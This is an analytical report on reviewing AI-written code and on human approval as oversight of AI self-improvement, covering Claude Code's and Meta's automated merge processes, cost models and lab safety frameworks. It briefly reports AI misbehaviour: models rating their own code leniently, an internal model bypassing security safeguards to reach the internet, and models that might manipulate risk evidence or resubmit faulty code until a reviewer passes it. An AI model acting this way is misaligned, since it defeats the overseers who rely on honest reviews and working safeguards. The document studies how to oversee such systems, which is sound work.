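An AI reviewer could also judge its own code too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and then rate the fixes from 0 to 10. Models rated a fix higher when it appeared as their own work than when the researchers attributed the identical fix to another model. Developers create a similar situation when they ask a coding agent to check a change it has just made.

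Other experiments found no such favouritism. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing, using corrections that a program had confirmed to be right. Models rejected these corrections no more often when they had written the text themselves than when they had not. The task was following written instructions, not programming. *Style, Not Self* (2026) did use code, and found that apparent self-preference was mostly a preference for documentation. When only one of two solutions came with a written explanation, Claude chose that one 84% of the time when comparing its own work with another model's, and 76% of the time when two other models had written the solutions. Once the researchers removed such surface differences, no significant preference remained.

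The results fit together if the bias depends on the model seeing the code as its own. In that case, a company can avoid much of it by starting the review in a new session, which contains the code but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) concludes that a second review helps when it is done in a new session. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports a similar finding from Anthropic. When Claude generated structured files, a separate grader that checked the work against written criteria raised the success rate by up to ten percentage points.

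A fresh session hides the author's reasoning from the reviewer, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks and a different model might have. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) examined a personal log of 51 changes that Claude had passed and a second model then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These changes all came from one person's projects, and another review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs. The CRBugBench result for mixed teams is evidence against a benefit from using different models, and it is based on far more changes.

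Results also depend on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite results. The most plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5's drafts still contained errors it could catch on a second pass, while Claude had already removed most of the errors it could see. A reviewer that edits code can also do damage, and some second passes broke working programs. Reviewing in a fresh session costs almost nothing and is worth doing everywhere. Each laboratory could decide whether to pay for a second company's model by planting bugs in its own code and recording which ones each model finds.

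### Checking the specification instead of the code

Tests make different mistakes from reviewers, because they run the program instead of judging the code by reading it. *More Effort or a Different Model?* cites research finding that AI checkers that run code and those that only read it work best together. But an agent that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. Osmani therefore recommends three kinds of test that are less likely to pass incorrect code.

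An end-to-end test simulates a user, for example by putting an item in the basket, paying and checking that the confirmation page appears. A property test uses thousands of automatically generated inputs to check a rule that should always hold, such as that an account balance never falls below zero. A differential test gives the same inputs to an old system and its replacement, and reports any difference. Differential tests suit large rewrites, but they preserve the old system's bugs unless someone lists the intentional differences.

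If a bug appears on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time. A machine-checked proof covers every input. A person, or increasingly an AI, writes a precise specification of what the program should do and a mathematical argument that the program always meets it. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker then checks each step of the argument and rejects any that doesn't follow. Nobody has to read the code or the argument, even if the author was careless or dishonest.

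A person still has to decide whether the specification matches what they meant. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules this out, but a program that is too slow to use would still pass. Property tests have the same weakness. A common one checks that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original, but a program that leaves every message unchanged would pass.

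A specification may be 30 lines long when the program has 3,000, so checking the specification instead could save a reviewer a lot of reading. But the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were small specifications, and programmers caught only 49% of the wrong ones. They did better when they compared each condition with a written description, so reviewers of specifications might do the same. Reviewers can also try to think of an absurd program that would satisfy the specification, like the one that returns an empty list.

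Proofs will help an AI laboratory most with components whose purpose people can state exactly, such as the code that controls access to a model's weights or splits a calculation across many chips. They will help less with experiments. Someone can prove that a program calculates a model's average score correctly, but the proof can't show that the score measures what the researchers wanted to know. It also can't show that the test questions were absent from the training data, unless someone thought to require it.

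## Which changes can be merged without a person reading them?

Tests, proofs and AI reviewers all miss some faults, and a person who reads the change may catch some of those. But agents now produce more changes than people can read, so some companies sort changes by risk and let the safest ones merge on automated checks alone. Anthropic's Claude Code team and Meta have both described how they do this and report encouraging results, though neither shows what people would have caught in the changes that nobody read.

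### When a review pays for itself

Human review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the change has a fault, d is the catch rate, L is the loss that catching the fault would avoid, and C is the cost of the review and the delay it causes.

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of the faults, and a review costs $50. If a typical fault would cost $400, a review prevents an average of $10 in losses, which is less than its price, so the company should skip it. If a fault would cost $100,000, the same review prevents an average of $2,500 in losses. The break-even loss is $2,000 per fault, but it depends heavily on the fault rate, the catch rate and the price of a review.

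| Situation | p | d | C | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 50% | $50 | $2,000 |
| Waiting for the review costs another $150 | 5% | 50% | $200 | $8,000 |
| An AI reviewer first removes three fifths of the faults | 2% | 50% | $50 | $5,000 |
| The same, but people tend to miss the remaining faults too | 2% | 20% | $50 | $12,500 |

The last two rows show why better automated checks weaken the case for human review. Better checks leave fewer faults for reviewers to find, and the remaining faults may be ones that people also find hard to catch.

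If the reviewers have no spare time, reading a change costs more than $50, because it means leaving another unread. The company should then rank its changes by p × d × L and have people read from the top until their time runs out. To do this, it only needs to know which changes are riskier than others, which is easier than putting a dollar value on each.

L includes later harm as well as the immediate damage. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends on what happens when it breaks, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. A confusing function does little harm in a prototype that someone will rewrite next week, but in a payment system it can slow every later change for ten years.

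### Where the rule fails

Companies rarely know p. If 300 changes of some kind have merged without a fault, the true rate could be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For a possible loss of $100,000, review stops paying for itself only when p falls below 0.1%, and a company needs about 3,000 changes without a fault to show that p is that low. By then it may have switched to a new model, which makes different mistakes. The rule also depends on faults being accidental. An attacker who knows which changes skip review will try to hide malicious code in one of them, and the past fault rate is little help in estimating that risk.

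Rare disasters cause a related problem. Say one change in 100,000 causes a loss of $100 million. The average loss is $1,000 per change, so a reviewer who would catch half of these disasters saves $500 per change, ten times the cost of the review. But a company that merges 10,000 such changes has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Judging by its records, review would look like a waste of money.

The rule also fails when nobody can undo the loss. A company that can absorb a thousand losses of $10,000 over several years may not survive losing the same $10 million at once. Some losses, such as a leak of medical records, are also hard to express in dollars. For changes that could cause such losses, it makes more sense to require a person's approval whatever the estimated p. Even then, a reviewer who misses half of the faults is weak protection against irreversible harm, so the company also needs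 to limit what the code can do in case the reviewer is wrong.

### How the Claude Code team sorts its changes

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, whose repository is separate from the one behind Anthropic's company-wide merge figures. In the team's October 2026 account, Wang and two colleagues argue that whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without any increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change receives and how long the change waits for a person. It uses reverts and incidents as guardrail metrics, because time saved on review is no gain if people spend it repairing what bad code breaks.

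A change goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before submission | Claude runs the tests, the build and a style checker, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session |
| Automated checks | Tests run on every supported platform, and a failure blocks the merge |
| AI review | One group of agents looks for bugs and a separate pass looks for security flaws; an unresolved finding from either blocks the merge |
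| Human approval | A classifier assigns a risk tier that requires no person, one or two |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the newest version of the codebase with the change added |
| Release | Anthropic's staff use the change first, then users who get the latest version, then users of the stable version |
| Recovery | The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble, and can switch the feature off or revert the change |

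The merge queue catches faults that a reviewer looking at only one change could not see. For example, one agent might rename a function while another writes code that uses the old name. Each change would pass its tests alone, but the two together would break the program.

According to paddo, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks always need a person, whatever risk the classifier assigns them, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These exceptions cover cases where the decision rule is weak. For example, a broken updater could stop the company from delivering the fix. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* gives a similar list of work that still needs human experts, including legal risk and security-sensitive code, but adds that the balance will change as models improve.

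Other companies can now set up something similar. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, three agents that review a pull request, repair it and, in a public beta, approve it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, calls approval the most delicate of the three and notes that GitHub had introduced the same feature with Copilot in September. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that each project has a policy file that can set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. When several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The system reads the policy from the project's main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it. Similarly, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, when Claude prepares a pull request with the new "/ship" command, it won't commit changes to the files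 that set its own rules, so a person has to commit them.

### The fifty-round review

One of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and sends the change back for the author to rethink, which paddo considers one of the best parts of the process.

The limit saves computing time and may also prevent errors. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly passes a faulty version 5% of the time, and the author keeps submitting new versions that are still faulty. If each review were independent, the chance that at least one faulty version passes would be about 14% after three submissions and about 92% after fifty. In practice, reviews by the same model are far from independent, so the second figure would be lower, but an agent that can keep resubmitting still has many chances to get a faulty version passed.

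The team also tests the AI reviewer on past incidents, and drops any change to the reviewer's model, instructions or tools that doesn't raise its score on them. InfoQ reports that the team acknowledges it still lacks a control, and paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude.

### What the falling revert rate can't prove

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team made 20% more reverts in total. The average change became safer by this measure, but users may have run into as many faults as before.

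A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the review process caused the improvement. Anthropic's models improved over the summer, so Claude may have written better code to begin with. The team may have split its work into smaller changes, which would lower the share reverted even if each feature had as many faults as before. Engineers may also have switched off broken features instead of reverting the changes behind them. Changes merged in late September had only about two weeks to cause problems before the team published its figures.

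Even if the process as a whole caused the result, the comparison doesn't show which part of it helped. The team might have got the same result with stricter tests and the old approval rules, or a better one by having a person read more of the changes. The comparison is still useful evidence that dropping most human reading wasn't a disaster, because reverts would very probably have risen if it had let in many obvious faults.

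Staged release and quick recovery work best for faults that people notice at once. In April 2026, before the period these figures cover, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints that Claude had got worse to three changes: one to how much Claude reasoned by default, one meant to improve efficiency that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. The company had spent about a month investigating the complaints. Changes like these don't crash the program. A new default or instruction may be only a line long, so a classifier that judged risk by diff size would have put some of them in the lowest tier.

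### Meta's low-risk changes

Meta has published much more detail about a similar system. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average change merged by a person more than doubled in size in a year. Coding agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in changes per developer. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

The company's answer is RADAR, which decides whether a change can merge without human review. The conditions depend on where the change came from.

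| Source of the change | How it can avoid human review |
|---|---|
| A program that makes the same fixed edit in many places | People approve the program once, and its individual changes then go through |
| A program that uses a language model to write each edit | Every change must pass fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer |
| An agent following a saved set of instructions, called a runbook | The same checks, plus a clean record over 60 days and a daily limit |
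| A person | The change must be among the safest 5% by default and pass the AI reviewer; stricter checks then decide whether a colleague still has to read it after the merge |

The risk score comes from a model that predicts whether a change will cause an incident. Changes from runbooks with a strong record qualify if they are in the safest half, while most other AI-written changes must be in the safest fifth. The AI reviewer then reads the code and approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as deleting unused code or adding tests. Approved changes from agents wait for a set time before merging so a person can still object. RADAR never handles certain code, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.

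The risk score is useful but can miss many harmful changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the others, so reviewers should start there. But the 90% that looked safe would still include 40% of the harmful changes. One part of Meta effectively switches the score off for AI-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

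By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to finish a change was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes. No duration can fall by more than 100%, and Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a cut of roughly 70%. The median time changes spent in review, including waiting for it, fell by 35%.

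These safety figures mostly show that RADAR is good at picking safe changes. Suppose one in 50,000 simple changes causes an incident, and one in 1,000 complicated changes does, whether or not a person reads them. If RADAR took all the simple changes and people reviewed the rest, RADAR's changes would have a fiftieth of the incident rate of the others, even if its reviews prevented nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

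The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62% of those. Counting only merged changes would multiply both rates by at most 1.6, so the incident rate would still be no more than about a thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

One footnote comes closer to the right comparison. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded, though the wording is unclear, that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. In the decision rule, that would put d near zero for these changes, making review pointless however large the loss. The experts made this judgement in hindsight and work at the company that built the system, so it deserves some caution.

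Meta originally admitted changes from the safest quarter and later widened this to the safest half, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say that safety held up, but they give no earlier approval rate and report no statistical test of the difference. Companies have a strong reason to widen the low-risk tier, because the safest changes are often too few to help much. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a company that began by automatically approving changes that affected only tests. This worked well, but there were only a handful of such changes a week, so the reviewers' load barely changed. The company then moved on to other low-risk changes, with an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model separately reviewing each one.

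### Putting people back

Amazon, by contrast, responded to outages in early 2026 by requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. The Pragmatic Engineer blamed the outages on Amazon's own AI agents. Amazon disputed such accounts, saying that only one of the incidents it had examined involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

The disagreement matters because whether the rule applies depends on how a change was made. If Amazon's account is correct, the new approvals would have applied to at most one of those incidents. A rule based on how much damage a change could do would have covered the others too, including mistakes people made without AI help. If The Pragmatic Engineer is correct, the rule covers the right changes, though senior engineers will still miss some faults.

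A fall in outages after the new rule wouldn't prove that the rule worked either. Companies tend to add approvals after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better whatever they do. The same applies to the similar rule that one of Chen and Stratton's interviewees described.

Meta restores human review more selectively. If a runbook causes an incident, its changes lose their exemption from human review for at least as long as the incident stays in the 60-day record, and Meta can block the runbook permanently. A runbook also loses the exemption if its changes are often reverted or human reviewers often reject them. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently because of their histories. This focuses reviewers on runbooks with recent problems without delaying other changes. The weakness is that the incident has to happen first, which is acceptable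 for a broken button but not for an irreversible loss.

### Is review the right way to share knowledge?

So far, catching faults is the only benefit of review in the decision rule. If reading a change also teaches the reviewer something worth $60, a $50 review pays for itself even when the code has no faults. Brian Houck of DX and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, have publicly disagreed about whether reviewers learn that much.

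Houck argues that companies will miss human review when it's gone, because it is how teams share knowledge and how junior engineers learn to think like experienced ones. He wants AI to take over routine checks so that people can concentrate on judgement, and he praises Meta for choosing carefully which changes to automate. He also blames teams for part of their backlog. In a Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. But he doesn't think people can just review more. His earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. In a 40-hour week, that is enough time for about 17 changes at ten minutes each.

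In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) accepts that teams need all these benefits but asks why teams should wait until the code is finished to get them. A team that wants to compare several designs should do so before building one. A junior engineer learns more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading their comments a day later. Laycock would also turn important design decisions into automated tests, such as one that fails if the billing code starts to depend on the website's layout.

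Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, including major changes to the architecture, changes that cross a security boundary, and anything the team feels unsure about. Houck would send much the same changes to people, so in practice they disagree mainly about routine changes. Laycock is also unimpressed by AI reviewers that replace a person in an otherwise unchanged process, which she calls "automating the ceremony".

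Laycock has the better argument about routine changes. A silent approval teaches nobody anything, and about half of the changes at the company that He and colleagues followed received one. An engineer also doesn't learn much from reading the two hundredth deletion of unused code. But her alternative takes time too. Two engineers who plan a feature together for an hour use two hours of work before an agent writes any code. A company under pressure could easily drop the reviews and never schedule the planning sessions, which would lead to the loss of understanding that Houck warns about.

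Neither company that automated its reviews has shown that this hasn't happened. Adams and colleagues analysed who reviews whose code and say the trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI, so it matters more whether somebody still understands each part well enough to repair it when the agents can't.

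### Letting in less code

Another option is to produce fewer changes. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, makes this case in *The Final Bottleneck*, drawing on the experience of open-source projects. He points out that when work arrives faster than people can process it, a bigger queue only delays the failure. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he was writing. After a while, many such changes no longer fit the current code, and the contributors may have lost interest in merging them. A project called Pi avoids this by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

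The decision rule leaves out the option of rejecting a change unread, because it assumes that the change will be merged with or without review. Suppose an agent proposes a small improvement worth $30 in a part of the code where a fault could cost $100,000. Merging it unread is too risky, and reviewing it costs $50, so the best decision is to reject it unread. Few people bothered with improvements this small when writing code took days, but agents can propose hundreds of them overnight.

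Limits on incoming code suit an open-source project where a few volunteers receive changes from thousands of strangers. A company loses more by turning useful work away, but it can still limit particular sources. Meta caps the changes each runbook (a set of instructions) can merge at between 10 and 2,000 a day, depending on the runbook's record. The cap also limits the damage a bad runbook can do before anyone notices.

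Ronacher's deeper reason for keeping people involved is that machines can't take responsibility for what they produce. He argues that the people who do take responsibility must be able to understand it, and that they will remain the bottleneck as long as the responsibility is theirs. He admits that he doesn't know how this will work if the pace keeps rising.

Under the Claude Code team's motto, "You land it, you own it", a person is also responsible for each change but doesn't have to have read the code. This can work when the owner can watch the release and reverse it if something breaks. It works less well when the damage is permanent, because the owner can then only explain what happened, and may not understand the code well enough to do that.

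## Could compulsory human approval slow recursive improvement on purpose?

Companies usually treat the time people spend on approvals as a drawback, but the delay could be useful to those who want AI development to slow down. The strongest version of their proposal would require people to understand and approve each step by which AI improves AI. An improvement that nobody understands would have to wait until somebody does, so AI could not improve faster than people can understand the changes.

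Requiring people to understand each change matters more than requiring them to approve it. A laboratory can get around a fixed approval time by making bigger changes, but those also take people longer to understand.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has also said that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that without a slowdown this could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

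A rule requiring human approval could still allow fast progress. Suppose a laboratory's agents find 1,000 improvements to its training methods each month, and its researchers can understand only 50 well enough to approve them. The rule blocks 95% of the improvements, but the researchers will choose the most valuable 50 to study. If those 50 provide half of the total gain, the laboratory advances half as fast as it would without the rule.

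### Code, training runs and internal use

The most burdensome rule would require human approval of every code change. At Anthropic's pace in September 2026, this would take hundreds of full-time reviewers. Most of the code they read would have little to do with recursive improvement, because a laboratory's code also runs its website and billing. They could also miss an experiment that changes how the laboratory trains its models, if it uses code that nobody merges.

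Large training runs are much easier to control than individual code changes. A laboratory starts few of them, and each needs many chips, so a rule could require human approval for runs above a set amount of computing power. But people could approve a run without understanding the thousands of agent-written changes that went into it. A laboratory can also improve a model after the main run, or get more out of an existing model with better tools, without another large run.

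The third place for a gate is just before a laboratory starts using a new model internally. That use closes the feedback loop, because a model can't speed up research until researchers use it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new model when a laboratory updates its models continually.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying its own 14-day version. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

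Nobody has to understand anything before this waiting period ends, so it is not an approval. It also slows research less than a full stop would, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model doubles the speed of research, two weeks with the old model achieve as much as one week with the new one, so a two-week wait delays the laboratory by seven days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six generations would gain at most 84 days, and calls the offer inadequate. His figure assumes no progress during the waits. If each generation doubles the speed of research and the old model keeps working, the gain is only about 42 days.

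### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations will generally need two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before acting on it.

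Article 14 doesn't cover AI-written code inside a laboratory, because programming isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, policing and credit scoring. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. A coding agent that a laboratory also sells would not qualify for the second exemption, but Article 14 still wouldn't apply unless programming were added to the high-risk list.

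The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the EU's code of practice and California's law, includes loss of control among its risk tiers. These duties require companies to assess and reduce risks, which they can do without having a person read each change.

California's SB 53 deals more directly with what happens inside a laboratory. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The framework must also cover how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Developers have to follow the framework and regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. Using a coding agent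 to write its successor's training code is clearly internal use. But SB 53 lets developers choose their methods, so a framework that relies on AI reviewers could comply.

Software-security standards and open-source projects have more specific rules about who reads code.

| Rule | What it requires | AI-written code inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA, an industry standard against software tampering | At the highest level for source code, two trusted people agree to each change to a protected branch | Covered if the laboratory adopts that level, except for code that never reaches a protected branch |
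| PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard | If a company relies on manual review, someone other than the author reads the change and management approves it | Covered only if the code is part of a system that handles card payments |
| The Secure Software Development Framework of NIST, the American standards agency | The organisation chooses human review, automated analysis or both | Covered if the laboratory adopts it, but automated analysis can be enough |
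| Contribution policies of Linux and LLVM, two large open-source projects | A human contributor reviews AI-written code and takes responsibility for it | Covered only when staff submit the code to those projects |

The laboratories' safety frameworks address AI research, but their approvals concern models, not individual changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if capability normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

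In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even a full doubling on that measure wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold, because the policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

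Code review appears in the policy only among measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the company's risk reports and decide whether development can go ahead. The board and a separate trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

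OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI can't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", which for self-improvement means fully automated AI research, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company decides for itself whether a model has reached this threshold. In OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside group had evaluated.

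At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve a written safety case before the general release of a model with critical capabilities, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case approach to large-scale internal use of models that are advanced enough at AI research, which comes close to requiring approval before such use. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

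None of these laws or frameworks requires a person to understand each step by which AI improves AI.

### Companies can loosen their own rules

A laboratory that writes its own approval rule can change it when following the rule becomes a disadvantage. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay in only a few situations, such as when it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model. That promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has the lead, which is when a delay would most weaken its competitive position.

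Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's own views on the rewrite, adds that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair description of the policy, but it means the old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed.

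Laboratories have tightened their rules too. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait, paused the general release of new frontier models, and postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It said it would delay the run further if its safety work wasn't ready. The company made these decisions just after its stock-market debut, when it had strong reasons to hurry. But it chose 14 days after recommending 60 to 90, and it could also choose to drop the wait entirely.

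A better safeguard is to give someone outside the company the power to refuse approval. Under the law Amodei outlines, government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as public release. SB 53 offers weaker protection. A large developer can still loosen an approval rule in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

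### When approval becomes a formality

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can also do harm, because requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and lets officials blame the overseer when it fails.

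The same could happen at an AI laboratory. Silent approvals, which are already common, could satisfy a law that required a person to approve every change. The laboratory could then truthfully tell the public that people had approved everything its AI built, which would reassure the public more than it should.

Green would require an agency to show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes, and then to submit the plan for public review before adopting the algorithm. A laboratory could meet the first condition by planting faults in its own changes and publishing how many its reviewers caught. If they caught about half, as in the experiments on ordinary programs and assertions, a regulator would know not to rely on their approval alone.

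*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that, to be effective, overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention, and the right intentions. A tired engineer with thirty changes to review and a target for merged code may have only the first. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions and to decide in groups.

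Fewer but more thorough checkpoints would let reviewers pay closer attention and learn more. In one day, fifty reviewers working six hours each can spend about one minute on each of 17,000 changes. If they instead spent ten working days on a single new model, they would have 3,000 hours to study how its developers made it and how it behaves. They would miss many small coding errors but have a real chance of noticing if nobody could explain why the model had improved.

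A minimum review time would stop managers from rushing reviewers, but reviewers could still let the time pass without reading anything. A laboratory could test whether reviewers understand an improvement by asking them to predict, before seeing the result, what will happen when researchers remove part of it. Reviewers who understand the improvement should predict better than those who have only read a summary.

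These remedies weaken as AI does more of the analysis. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI may also produce much of the evidence used to assess risk, and could manipulate it. Approvers would then need some evidence produced without the model under review.

### Developers elsewhere may not wait

A laboratory that waits for human understanding loses time to competitors that don't. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. If a company had a three-month lead and its rivals never paused, about six delays of 14 days each, or a single delay of 90 days, would use up that lead.

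Häggström thinks this is the wrong calculation, arguing that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. That follows if the danger is as great as he believes and if stopping would delay it. Anthropic disputes the second condition, arguing that if one laboratory paused alone, it would mainly change which company is in front.

Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy careful companies to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". Events in autumn 2026 give him some support. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic announced a delay two months later. But OpenAI was responding to an incident,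 and neither company has promised to keep waiting if the other resumes training.

A law could bind every developer in one country. The United States now has only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September. It provides for four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

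### Can outsiders check that a review took place?

A reviewer's understanding of a code change is harder to verify than a large training run, which at least uses chips and electricity. An approval log can record who clicked a button and when, but not whether that person understood the change, and the company controls the log.

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wants every leading laboratory to have such evaluators, with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting of Anthropic's published reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside the company could look at what the reports leave out. They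 might not be able to tell the public what they find, however, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

An evaluator with that kind of access could compare the number of changes each person approved with the hours they worked. Someone who approved 400 changes in a day can't have understood them all. The evaluator could also ask people to explain a few of their approvals, chosen at random, without notes.

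A waiting period is easier to check, because an evaluator can look at who used the new model during its first 14 days. The purpose of that use would sometimes be hard to judge. Staff may use the model for safety work during the wait, and some of what they learn, such as how to make a model follow instructions more reliably, would also make its successor more capable.

### Anthropic's conditions for a coordinated slowdown

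In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

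Anthropic thinks this would be harder than arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that also have ordinary purposes. Developers would be very tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems before, including for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but developing the technology and the trust took decades.

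Human approval could supply part of such an agreement. For example, the parties could bar laboratories from using a significantly better model for AI research until a panel that includes outsiders approves it. The panel's approval would end the pause, but someone would still have to detect any laboratory that used the model without approval. No agreement yet meets these conditions, and Anthropic's recent delays don't depend on one.

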